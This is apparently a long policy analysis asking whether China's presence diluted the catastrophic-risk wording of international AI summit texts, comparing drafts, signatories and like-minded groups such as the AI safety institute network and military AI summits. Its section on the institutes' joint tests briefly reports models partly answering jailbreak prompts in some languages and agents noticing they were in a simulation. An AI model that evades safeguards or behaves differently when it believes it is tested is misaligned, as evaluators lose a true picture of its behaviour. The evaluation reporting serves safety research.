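It is difficult to find out what happened to many of the smaller promises. The Seoul ministers planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on testing guidelines, but they set no date and named nobody to report on progress. The platforms that New Delhi took note of are less than a year old. No summit text created a permanent body to check whether promises were kept. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that the series still relied on an "ad hoc secretariat" and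 on agendas set by each host. When the agenda changes, an unfinished promise can drop off it. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* makes this complaint about Paris, where the programme had no place for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had pledged at Seoul.

In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI undertook to track what governments had agreed at all four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". This is welcome, though it is a little odd that the governments themselves had no such record after four summits.

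### A ranking

The Seoul ministers' statement goes deepest in what it calls on governments to do about catastrophic risk, followed in order by Bletchley, the Seoul leaders' declaration, Paris, and New Delhi.

The two ends of this ranking are fairly firm. Only the Seoul ministers' statement contains a promise with a deadline, which governments missed. At the other end, it is hard to think of anything a government could do to break the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration takes note of a voluntary charter, but governments did that simply by endorsing the text. Having ninety signatories rather than ten makes a text that promises almost nothing broader, but no deeper.

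The middle of the ranking is less certain. Bletchley ranks above the Seoul leaders' declaration because its signatories named the danger and said they would identify it, study it and perhaps act on it. But the annex to the leaders' declaration has more practical detail. It suggests sharing information about what models can do, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together. These steps are more concrete than a "global dialogue", but they only "may" be part of the cooperation. Someone who cares more about practical steps than about naming risks could reasonably swap the two. Paris would move up if energy use and jobs counted as much as catastrophic risk, since it produced more new bodies than either Seoul text.

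If depth is judged by results, the top of the ranking is doubtful as well. A promise of thresholds that never arrive changes very little about what governments do, though the Seoul ministers' promise may have encouraged researchers to work on the problem. Bletchley's vaguer promises led to more if the declaration deserves some credit for the later meetings and the scientific report, although Sunak had proposed the report before anyone endorsed the declaration. Bletchley might therefore rank above the Seoul ministers' statement, but all five texts would be close together.

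## Did China's presence cause the vague wording?

China endorsed the least demanding of the summit texts, the New Delhi Declaration, but not the most demanding, the Seoul ministers' statement. This is consistent with the argument that a reluctant rival weakens a text, but the summits also differed in host, size, date and American president, any of which could have affected the wording.

### The four summits compared

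The last column ranks the texts by how demanding they are on catastrophic risk, with 1 the most demanding. For Seoul, the table uses the ministers' statement.

| Summit | China endorsed | United States endorsed | Host's main interest | States | US president | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Safety | 28 | Biden | 2 |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | Yes | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 27 | Biden | 1 |
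| Paris, 2025 | Yes | No | Investment | 58 | Trump | 3 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Development | 90 | Trump | 4 |

If China was the least willing participant at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, those three texts should have gone only as far as China would accept. They should then be about equally weak, and Seoul's should be stronger.

The Seoul summit is the best evidence in the series for the argument that China's presence diluted the wording. It took place only six months after Bletchley, Britain hosted Bletchley and co-chaired Seoul, and almost the same number of states endorsed each text. The Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign, described dangerous capabilities in more detail and set a date for proposing thresholds.

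Still, the demanding wording may have caused China's absence from the list, rather than the other way round. China attended the ministers' session, but *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) reports that it "notably abstained" from the commitments made in Seoul. If Chinese officials saw the text and declined to sign it, their presence did not stop the others from adopting it. The ministers also had the Bletchley text to build on, and a second text on a subject is often more detailed than the first. The day before, ten like-minded leaders had endorsed a declaration without China's involvement, and it named no catastrophic harm.

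China's presence does not explain well why the Paris and New Delhi statements left out catastrophic harm. China had already endorsed a warning of such harm at Bletchley in 2023. Its presence could explain the later omissions only if it had since become much less willing to endorse such warnings, and there is little sign of that. CSIS noted that around the time of the Paris summit China announced a new body as its answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, although the body works differently from the British and American institutes.

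China was also "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year and took place in the capital of a strategic adversary (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Chinese diplomats could still have influenced the text by commenting on drafts from Beijing. But the weakest text came from the summit where China was least visible, which counts against the dilution argument.

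### What did China ask for at Bletchley?

There doesn't seem to be a public account of what Chinese negotiators asked for or blocked at Bletchley, and the indirect evidence is thin.

The British draft that Bloomberg described in mid-October 2023 warned of "catastrophic harm", and the word "catastrophic" stayed in the final declaration. So the Chinese negotiators either didn't object to the strongest word in the text or failed to remove it. They could have weakened other passages without anyone outside the talks knowing.

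China would presumably have resisted any limit on openly released models, since its vice minister defended open release in his speech. But the Seoul ministers didn't include such a limit either, and several governments had their own reasons to avoid the subject. France, for example, is home to Mistral, which publishes open-weight models.

### Who left catastrophic risk out of the Paris text?

The evidence about Paris is much better because several drafts are available. According to Worldcrunch, diplomats and experts usually work out a summit text over several weeks, leaving only a few disputed passages in brackets for the leaders to settle. The important bargaining therefore takes place before the speeches.

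The French preparations began well before Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. A working group on AI governance, with members from 29 states as well as companies and other organisations, met for seven months before the summit. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group looked for "points of consensus" and understood from the outset that governance did not always mean regulation. The co-chairs don't name the states, so it is unclear whether China was among them.

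In November 2024 France sent other EU governments a note on its plans that called the opportunities from AI "huge" (Council of the European Union, *AI Action Summit*, 2024). According to the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed EU governments drafts of the statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited their comments. It submitted a final version on 4 February, six days before the summit.

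Transformer's *Leaked* published the draft of 30 January in full. That draft already omitted catastrophic risk and the thresholds promised in Seoul. Transformer later called the adopted statement "identical" to the leak, which is nearly right. One sentence changed in between. In the leak, governments took note of work in other international forums, but in the copy of the Élysée statement that circulated in Brussels on 7 February, they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. The final text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, returned to the leaked wording.

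If somebody removed stronger language about risk, they did so before 30 January. The earlier January drafts might show this, but more likely the French never proposed such language. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and claimed there was no evidence for them, so France could have left the subject out without any objection from China.

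After the draft leaked, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Transformer that the failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI safety institute, found nothing concrete in the draft about technical research or government testing.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They disagree with Russell about whether the omission was wise, but none of them blamed China for it. If France chose to write about other subjects, its statement is not a diluted safety agreement.

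### Why did Washington and London refuse?

Transformer warned before the summit that the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" made an American signature doubtful. The hosts kept all three ideas in the text, and the United States refused to sign. This counts against another possible explanation, that France left out catastrophic risk to please the new American administration. A host trying to please Washington would surely have changed the title, which promised "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

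The American government didn't give an exact reason. CSIS reported that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio reported objections to mentions of existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. Neither the leaked draft nor the final text mentions existential risk, so Torchio may have been mistaken, or the Americans may have objected to an earlier draft. If they did, and France removed the passage for them, then the United States diluted the Paris text.

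JD Vance, the American vice president, gave a broader explanation in his speech. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said that European rules were burdening American companies. He also cautioned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of using AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. He didn't name China, but the reference was clear. Worldcrunch reported that he had left the official dinner the previous evening just before the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak.

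China's presence may have made the United States less willing to support the Paris statement, whether or not it affected the wording. But it probably wasn't the deciding factor, since the same US administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

Britain objected instead that the statement was too weak. A government spokesperson said that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". This objection doesn't fit Underdal's law, under which a state that would accept a strong text should also accept a weak one if the alternative is nothing. A government might still refuse a weak text to protest, or because it fears that signing would make the text look adequate. According to Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute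 had urged countries not to sign, thought they stayed away because the text was weak.

Others doubted Britain's explanation. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* whether Britain was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Tasioulas and colleagues also suspected that Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington, and that it already preferred lighter rules than the EU's. Bradley had said before the summit that Britain should consider refusing if the Americans did. These explanations are compatible with the official one, and it is hard to say how much each mattered, but none of them involves China weakening the text.

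### How much does the number of signatories explain?

Jessica Galissaire, of Renaissance Numérique, blamed the number of countries for the wording in Paris. When so many governments draft a text together, she told Davies, looking for the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". Her explanation doesn't depend on which governments take part. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, similarly argued that getting 89 parties to agree on the New Delhi text made its seven themes "broad and generic".

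The table supports the view that larger groups agree on weaker texts, since the two largest groups endorsed the two weakest. CSIS says that Britain limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder.

Still, most of the weakening from group size should have happened before Paris. With randomly scattered ceilings, as before, the lowest would average about 0.3 among Bletchley's 28 states, 0.2 among the 58 in Paris and 0.1 among the 90 in New Delhi, so the Bletchley text should have been nearly as weak as the other two. Like Rwanda and Chile in Seoul, most of the later arrivals also have no frontier developers for a strict rule to burden.

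The number of countries in a forum may matter more because it changes what they discuss. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the shift in focus from safety to AI adoption partly to the many countries that want access to the technology and fear missing out. These countries can fill the agenda with topics they care about more without objecting to a paragraph on catastrophic risk.

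In New Delhi, many of the signatures also came after the wording was settled. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, contains a draft already marked "revised", and the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), from 13 February, contains the same text. The final version from India's Ministry of External Affairs differs only in small language corrections.

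A week later, on 20 February, India's IT minister announced that there were more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. India delayed publication by a day to collect more, and the total eventually reached 92. The last twenty or so signed a text that was already vague, so they can't have caused the vagueness by bargaining. The undemanding wording probably helped attract so many signatories. A host that hopes for ninety signatures also has a reason not to propose anything demanding.

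### Did Washington set terms in New Delhi?

Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics found the New Delhi Declaration too generic to protect the public. One of them, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, thought that such wide endorsement, especially by the United States, which had not signed in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", but his government still signed the declaration.

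There seems to be no public account of what the United States required before it endorsed the text. The closest thing to a lead is DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), which notes that the declaration omitted "inclusivity" and that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" was renamed the "Trusted AI Commons". It is unclear who asked for either change.

The changes do match what the Americans had disliked in Paris. The New Delhi text doesn't mention the United Nations or use the words "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" or "safety". American negotiators may have demanded this, or India may have guessed what they would want, having co-chaired the Paris summit and seen the result. If there was bargaining, it was probably finished by 10 February, because the new name was already in that day's draft.

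However, India had its own reasons for choosing this wording. After the summit, S. Krishnan, the official who led work on the declaration, defended voluntary pledges in Das and Grover (2026), *Voluntary pledges are more effective*. He argued that the signatories had expressed an intent to follow them and that what matters is whether they do. The declaration's seven themes, which ranged from education to energy efficiency, were also those of India's summit. As in Paris, the host's programme largely determined what the governments wrote about.

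Both hosts also had commercial reasons to emphasise opportunity, since warning that AI might kill a great many people doesn't help attract investment. France announced €109 billion of investment around its summit. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, records pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure in India and describes a trend, starting in Paris, of hosts using the summits to attract money.

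The change of American president explains the New Delhi text better than the Paris one. France had begun planning a broader summit before Trump took office, and then published a statement that his government rejected. In New Delhi, his administration asked for a voluntary and vague text and may well have influenced the result, but India already favoured voluntary pledges.

### Did governments just lose interest over time?

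Time alone is a poor explanation because the texts weakened only after Seoul, where ministers went further than governments had at Bletchley. The evidence of danger was also growing. Scientists published the full International AI Safety Report shortly before Paris and another edition before New Delhi. Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that people in the corridors in New Delhi discussed loss of control and national security risks "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

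By 2025, AI was also a bigger business, and governments were more worried about falling behind. These pressures probably encouraged France and India to choose the agendas they did, so the effects of time and the host's agenda are hard to separate. But Bouverot could still have invited governments to discuss the overdue thresholds, even if they had then failed to agree on any.

### How much can four summits show?

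China's participation does not always keep catastrophic risk out of a text, since the Bletchley Declaration mentions it. A group without China will not necessarily be more specific about the danger either, as the Seoul leaders' declaration shows. People do make the absolute claims that these two cases disprove, although most opponents of China's invitation believed something less crude.

Four summits are too few to measure how much China's presence weakens a text, because the possible causes outnumber them. Between Seoul and Paris, the host, the size of the group and the American president all changed, and China joined the signatories. The Paris text could read exactly as it does if China's signature made no difference, or if China had blocked a stronger paragraph in early January 2025 and everyone involved had kept quiet about it.

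The comparison between Bletchley and Seoul has fewer of these problems, and it allows for a modest effect. Perhaps the Bletchley governments would have promised thresholds six months earlier if China had not attended. Even then, China's presence would have delayed one heavily hedged promise, which the governments that later made it did not keep. The drop from Bletchley to New Delhi is much larger, and China endorsed both texts, so its endorsement alone can't explain the difference. The best-supported explanation is the hosts' choice of subject, with American policy a plausible second cause in New Delhi.

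A fifth summit, due in Geneva in 2027, will add another case with a different host and guest list. The drafts of the Bletchley Declaration, with each government's comments, would be more useful for judging whether China's presence caused the vague wording.

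## Have groups without China gone further?

If China's presence keeps agreements shallow, governments should go further in groups that never included it. The like-minded states have had at least three good opportunities to do so since 2023: a network of their AI safety institutes, a G7 code of conduct for AI companies, and a legally binding treaty.

### A network of safety institutes

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders attached a short Statement of Intent on safety science to their *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The statement expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but it sets no date and names no members.

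Governments acted on this within six months. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement but were not initial members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, listed more than $11 million for research on synthetic content among the main announcements. Synthetic content is AI-generated text, images and sound, and research on it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

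The network's most substantial work has been three joint tests of AI models.

| | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Mainly Singapore, with Australia and Japan repeating one language each | Singapore, United Kingdom, EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |
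| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Several, not named |
| Subject | School mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge | Refusing harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |

The table leaves out a cybersecurity strand in the second exercise.

The three institutes ran the pilot mainly to learn how to work together, and they acknowledged in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that some of the tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They found that small differences in method could change the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. This matters for setting severe-risk thresholds, because two governments that measure the same model differently will not agree on whether it has crossed one.

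For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English level. In several languages, including Mandarin Chinese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

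The third exercise tested agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, such as retrieving somebody else's chat history or finding a fake passport. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of them on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

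Britain led the hacking strand. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process in each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

The institutes were more interested in methods than in results. In the second and third exercises they hid which model had produced which score, so nobody could use the scores to pressure a particular developer. But the exercises changed what some governments did. Kenyan officials would probably not have written ten fraud tasks for AI agents without the network, and it is hard to imagine so many governments separately translating the same prompts.

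Members did not all gain the same skills from the three exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of each institute's role and found no evidence that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the exercises. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not take part in the third.

Pairs of countries did some of the deeper work. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a test that South Korea and Singapore ran together.

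### The network without "safety"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain became the coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, presented the work as a way to build trust so that more people would adopt AI. The new name arguably describes the joint tests better than the old one, since the tests had been about measurement from the start.

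In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US agency NIST says that CAISI, its AI center, takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". So rivalry with China affects the network even though China is not a member.

In February 2026 the members published eight points they agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, these included that evaluators should know why they are running a test, report their methods and make the main findings easy to understand. Governments would probably not object to any of these. The members had not settled whether tests should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm, which is needed to set thresholds for severe risk.

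The network's first full guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises independent evaluators on choosing existing tests, getting a model to perform at its best, and finding errors in their code. A new evaluator would probably do better work after reading it. But it doesn't cover how to test a model's safeguards, measure its tendency to behave in certain ways, or study whether it helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Those are the tests that would show whether a model deceives its users or helps an amateur make a virus.

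The network plans to work on agents next and may cover these subjects later. So far in 2026, it has produced two documents but apparently no joint test. Adan and colleagues, writing in November, found no published exercise after the one in July 2025.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. In May 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 began the Hiroshima Process, its talks on advanced AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems.

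The G7's Hiroshima code, written without China, is perhaps the best comparison with the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed. Every G7 government also endorsed the declaration, and the two texts addressed much the same subject in the same week. The Hiroshima code is more specific. The Bletchley Declaration lists concerns about biotechnology, cybersecurity and "issues of control". Under the Hiroshima code, developers should look for ways their models could help someone acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code also covers offensive hacking and models that copy themselves or train other models.

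The code is also clearer about what developers should do. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release (including with outside experts), protecting model weights from theft, and publishing reports on significant new systems. At Bletchley, governments only encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans.

Still, a code for engineers has to be more detailed than a declaration by ministers, whoever writes it, and G7 officials had worked on the code for months. China's absence may have allowed the G7 to write more precise wording, but the seven governments chose to make the code voluntary for companies and placed almost no obligations on themselves. Each country may apply it in its own way.

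The code added little for the leading American companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models, protect the weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Companies that had not made these promises had more to change if they chose to follow the code.

In 2024, the leaders at Seoul mentioned the code in one sentence, promising to keep supporting efforts to put it into practice. The main result came in February 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework. It is a seven-part questionnaire on how a company identifies risks; manages them and secures its systems; reports on its models; handles incidents; labels AI-generated content; funds safety research; and tries to benefit society. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD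 publishes the answers.

About twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had filed reports by the end of April 2025. Outsiders can compare the reports because the questionnaire asks every company the same questions, and a company that had never described its precautions publicly would have to work some of them out before answering. But there is no minimum standard to meet, nobody inspects the laboratories, and companies can decline to answer without penalty. A company that had already published a detailed safety policy mostly has to describe it again in a different format.

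### A treaty that binds nobody yet

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted a Framework Convention on AI, which non-European countries can also join, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* lists the drafters as all 46 members, the EU, and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Argentina. The drafters included 57 states, about as many as endorsed the Paris statement, but not China.

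Unlike the summit texts, the convention legally binds the countries that ratify it. They must ensure that uses of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain. However, these duties are fairly general. States must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state that already has them can comply by keeping them.

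The exemptions matter more for catastrophic risk. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A military AI system would therefore be exempt, and an accident with an unreleased model might be too, depending on how a government interpreted the testing exception.

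The convention is also looser on private companies. Its full rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, which include the developers of nearly every frontier model, each state must "address" the risks but can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking other appropriate measures. Press reports during the negotiations named the United States, which has the most frontier developers, as the main government pushing to limit the rules to public bodies.

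So far, three signatories have declared what they will do about private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU and Norway chose to apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will do this through its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, three months before signing the convention. EU companies will therefore have to do little that EU law did not already require.

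By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The United States and Britain signed on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024, but have not ratified it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. More than two years after it opened for signature, the convention is not yet legally binding on anyone. It may eventually have more effect in countries with no AI law, which would have to check whether their existing rules were enough.

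### Trust and secrets

Supporters of smaller groups can reply that legal force and public promises are the wrong things to look for. Much safety work is technical, and some of it is dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains questions and answers that would help someone build one. A list of successful jailbreaks is also a set of instructions for attackers. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but "selective disclosure" of such material, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Governments will share it only with partners they trust, and most of the network's members do not trust China.

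A smaller group may also work faster. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compared three groups that could write safety standards. Fort rated the Seoul leaders' group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and thought it well suited to setting safety thresholds for frontier models. Adding China would slow the work but make it more legitimate. Fort thought the larger group would suit standards that build mutual trust, such as plans for responding to incidents, and suggested using both groups at once.

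The joint tests by Britain and the United States are good evidence for the argument about trust. Companies let the two countries' institutes examine models before release, and they would probably not have done so if Chinese officials had been involved. But the two governments have shared intelligence for decades, and leaving China out of a group of ten does not create that kind of relationship among its members. The network as a whole has published nothing comparable to the joint tests.

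The network's published tests needed much less trust. The pilot and the language tests used models that anyone could download, and most of the test questions were already public. A Chinese institute could have helped with those tests without learning any secrets. The institutes may exchange more sensitive findings in private. If so, the network is deeper than it looks, but outsiders have no good way of knowing by how much.

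Secrecy also can't explain the missing thresholds, because a government can publish a limit on what models may do without publishing its test questions. Fort's preferred group for the job still has not published shared limits, more than two years after Seoul.

### The same reluctance without China

All three groups did something useful, but none requires a government to stop a dangerous model or a company to withhold one. The objection to blaming China is that governments made the same choices in groups without it, so they must have had other reasons.

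In the five-state example, leaving out the fifth state raised the rule from 2 to 6 because the next-lowest ceiling was 6. Suppose the ceilings were 9, 8, 7, 2 and 2 instead. Leaving out one of the two reluctant states would not raise the rule, because the other would still refuse anything above 2. The United States seems to have been the other reluctant state on binding rules for private developers, and most of the states were probably reluctant on national security.

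These three cases are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be, because they involve many of the same governments. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU all belong to the network, take part in the G7 process and have signed the convention. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states are continuously active in the most significant international work on AI. If one of these governments is reluctant to regulate its companies, that reluctance will make all three groups shallow.

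The cases also do not show that China would accept whatever the others want. If an American government came to want binding limits on frontier models, China might become the obstacle, particularly if the limits covered open-weight releases. For now, leaving China out may protect secrets and allow somewhat more precise wording, as the Hiroshima code suggests, but it does not remove the like-minded states' own objections to binding rules.

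## What happened in military AI summits and at the United Nations?

The United States and China have also taken part in a series of summits on military AI and in a United Nations process on AI. At first, both countries supported the summits and the UN process. The wording, the membership and the American president then changed at different times, which makes it a little easier to tell whether demanding wording drives great powers away.

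### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Governments use them to discuss AI in weapons, intelligence analysis and software that advises commanders. The outcome texts are not legally binding, and a host can publish one without every government's agreement. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign, so reluctance should show up in who signs as well as in the wording. At each summit, about twenty or more governments attended without endorsing the text.

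| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States attending | More than 80 | More than 90 | 85 |
| States endorsing | About 60 | 61 | 45 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| US president | Biden | Biden | Trump |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The total for the 2023 summit is the least certain. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) refers to a list of countries but gives no total. The Dutch foreign minister put the number at more than 60 on the closing day (Hoekstra (2023), *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 a month later. That count included every permanent member of the UN Security Council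 except Russia. Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* also named the United States and China as signatories. A later Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, left China out, apparently by mistake.

The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports 61 endorsements and attendance by over 90 states at the Seoul summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI in Military* puts attendance at 96. Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook, reports 63 endorsements, so two states may have joined late. It adds that China, India and Israel took part but did not endorse the text, and that the hosts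 did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states signed the declaration on the day. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes three countries with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not the United States or China.

### What the military texts ask for

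The Call to Action that REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague mostly lists things that governments recognise, acknowledge or see a need for. On human control, the governments "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This is weaker than it sounds, because an officer can be accountable for an attack that software planned entirely. The text also mentions "human oversight" without describing it, and warns that armies which adopt AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, complained in iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* that states could develop whatever they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

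The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), went further on this point. Its endorsers acknowledged the need for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". They also called it crucial to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. This covers not only the launch order but also software that analyses radar signals and reports an incoming attack, because the software informs the decision even if a president makes it.

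In A Coruña the governments dropped the nuclear sentence and the phrase about control over the use of force. REAIM (2026), the text published there, says AI advising commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", with as much human involvement as is appropriate in the circumstances. But it has far more practical advice than the earlier two texts. It says armed forces should write testing requirements into their purchasing rules, limit each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails, and train operators before a system enters service. It also says governments should consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at most tasks, might outpace the methods for checking that systems are reliable.

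The governments strengthened their wording on human control between The Hague and Seoul, then weakened it in A Coruña, where they also added a good deal of detail on procedure.

### Did the wording drive China away?

China's refusal in Seoul is the best evidence for the claim that concrete wording drives away great powers. It had endorsed a vague text in 2023 but declined a firmer one nineteen months later. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, seemed to accept this as a consequence of progress. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that he told Reuters the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". He also thought the organisers would never win every country's support.

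The nuclear sentence is an obvious possible reason for China's objection, but China can't have objected to the whole idea. According to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, the leaders of China and the United States agreed about two months after Seoul that humans, not AI, should make decisions on using nuclear weapons. Perhaps Chinese officials disliked the broader Seoul wording, which referred to "informing" decisions. They may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, their main rival, and get the same promise in return.

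China may have had other reasons too. The Seoul text acknowledges an American initiative on military AI, the Political Declaration, that China had not joined. At The Hague, China's representative, Jian Tan, had also urged countries to work through the United Nations and to oppose "seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". But China endorsed the text of that summit, so a preference for the UN can't explain the change by itself.

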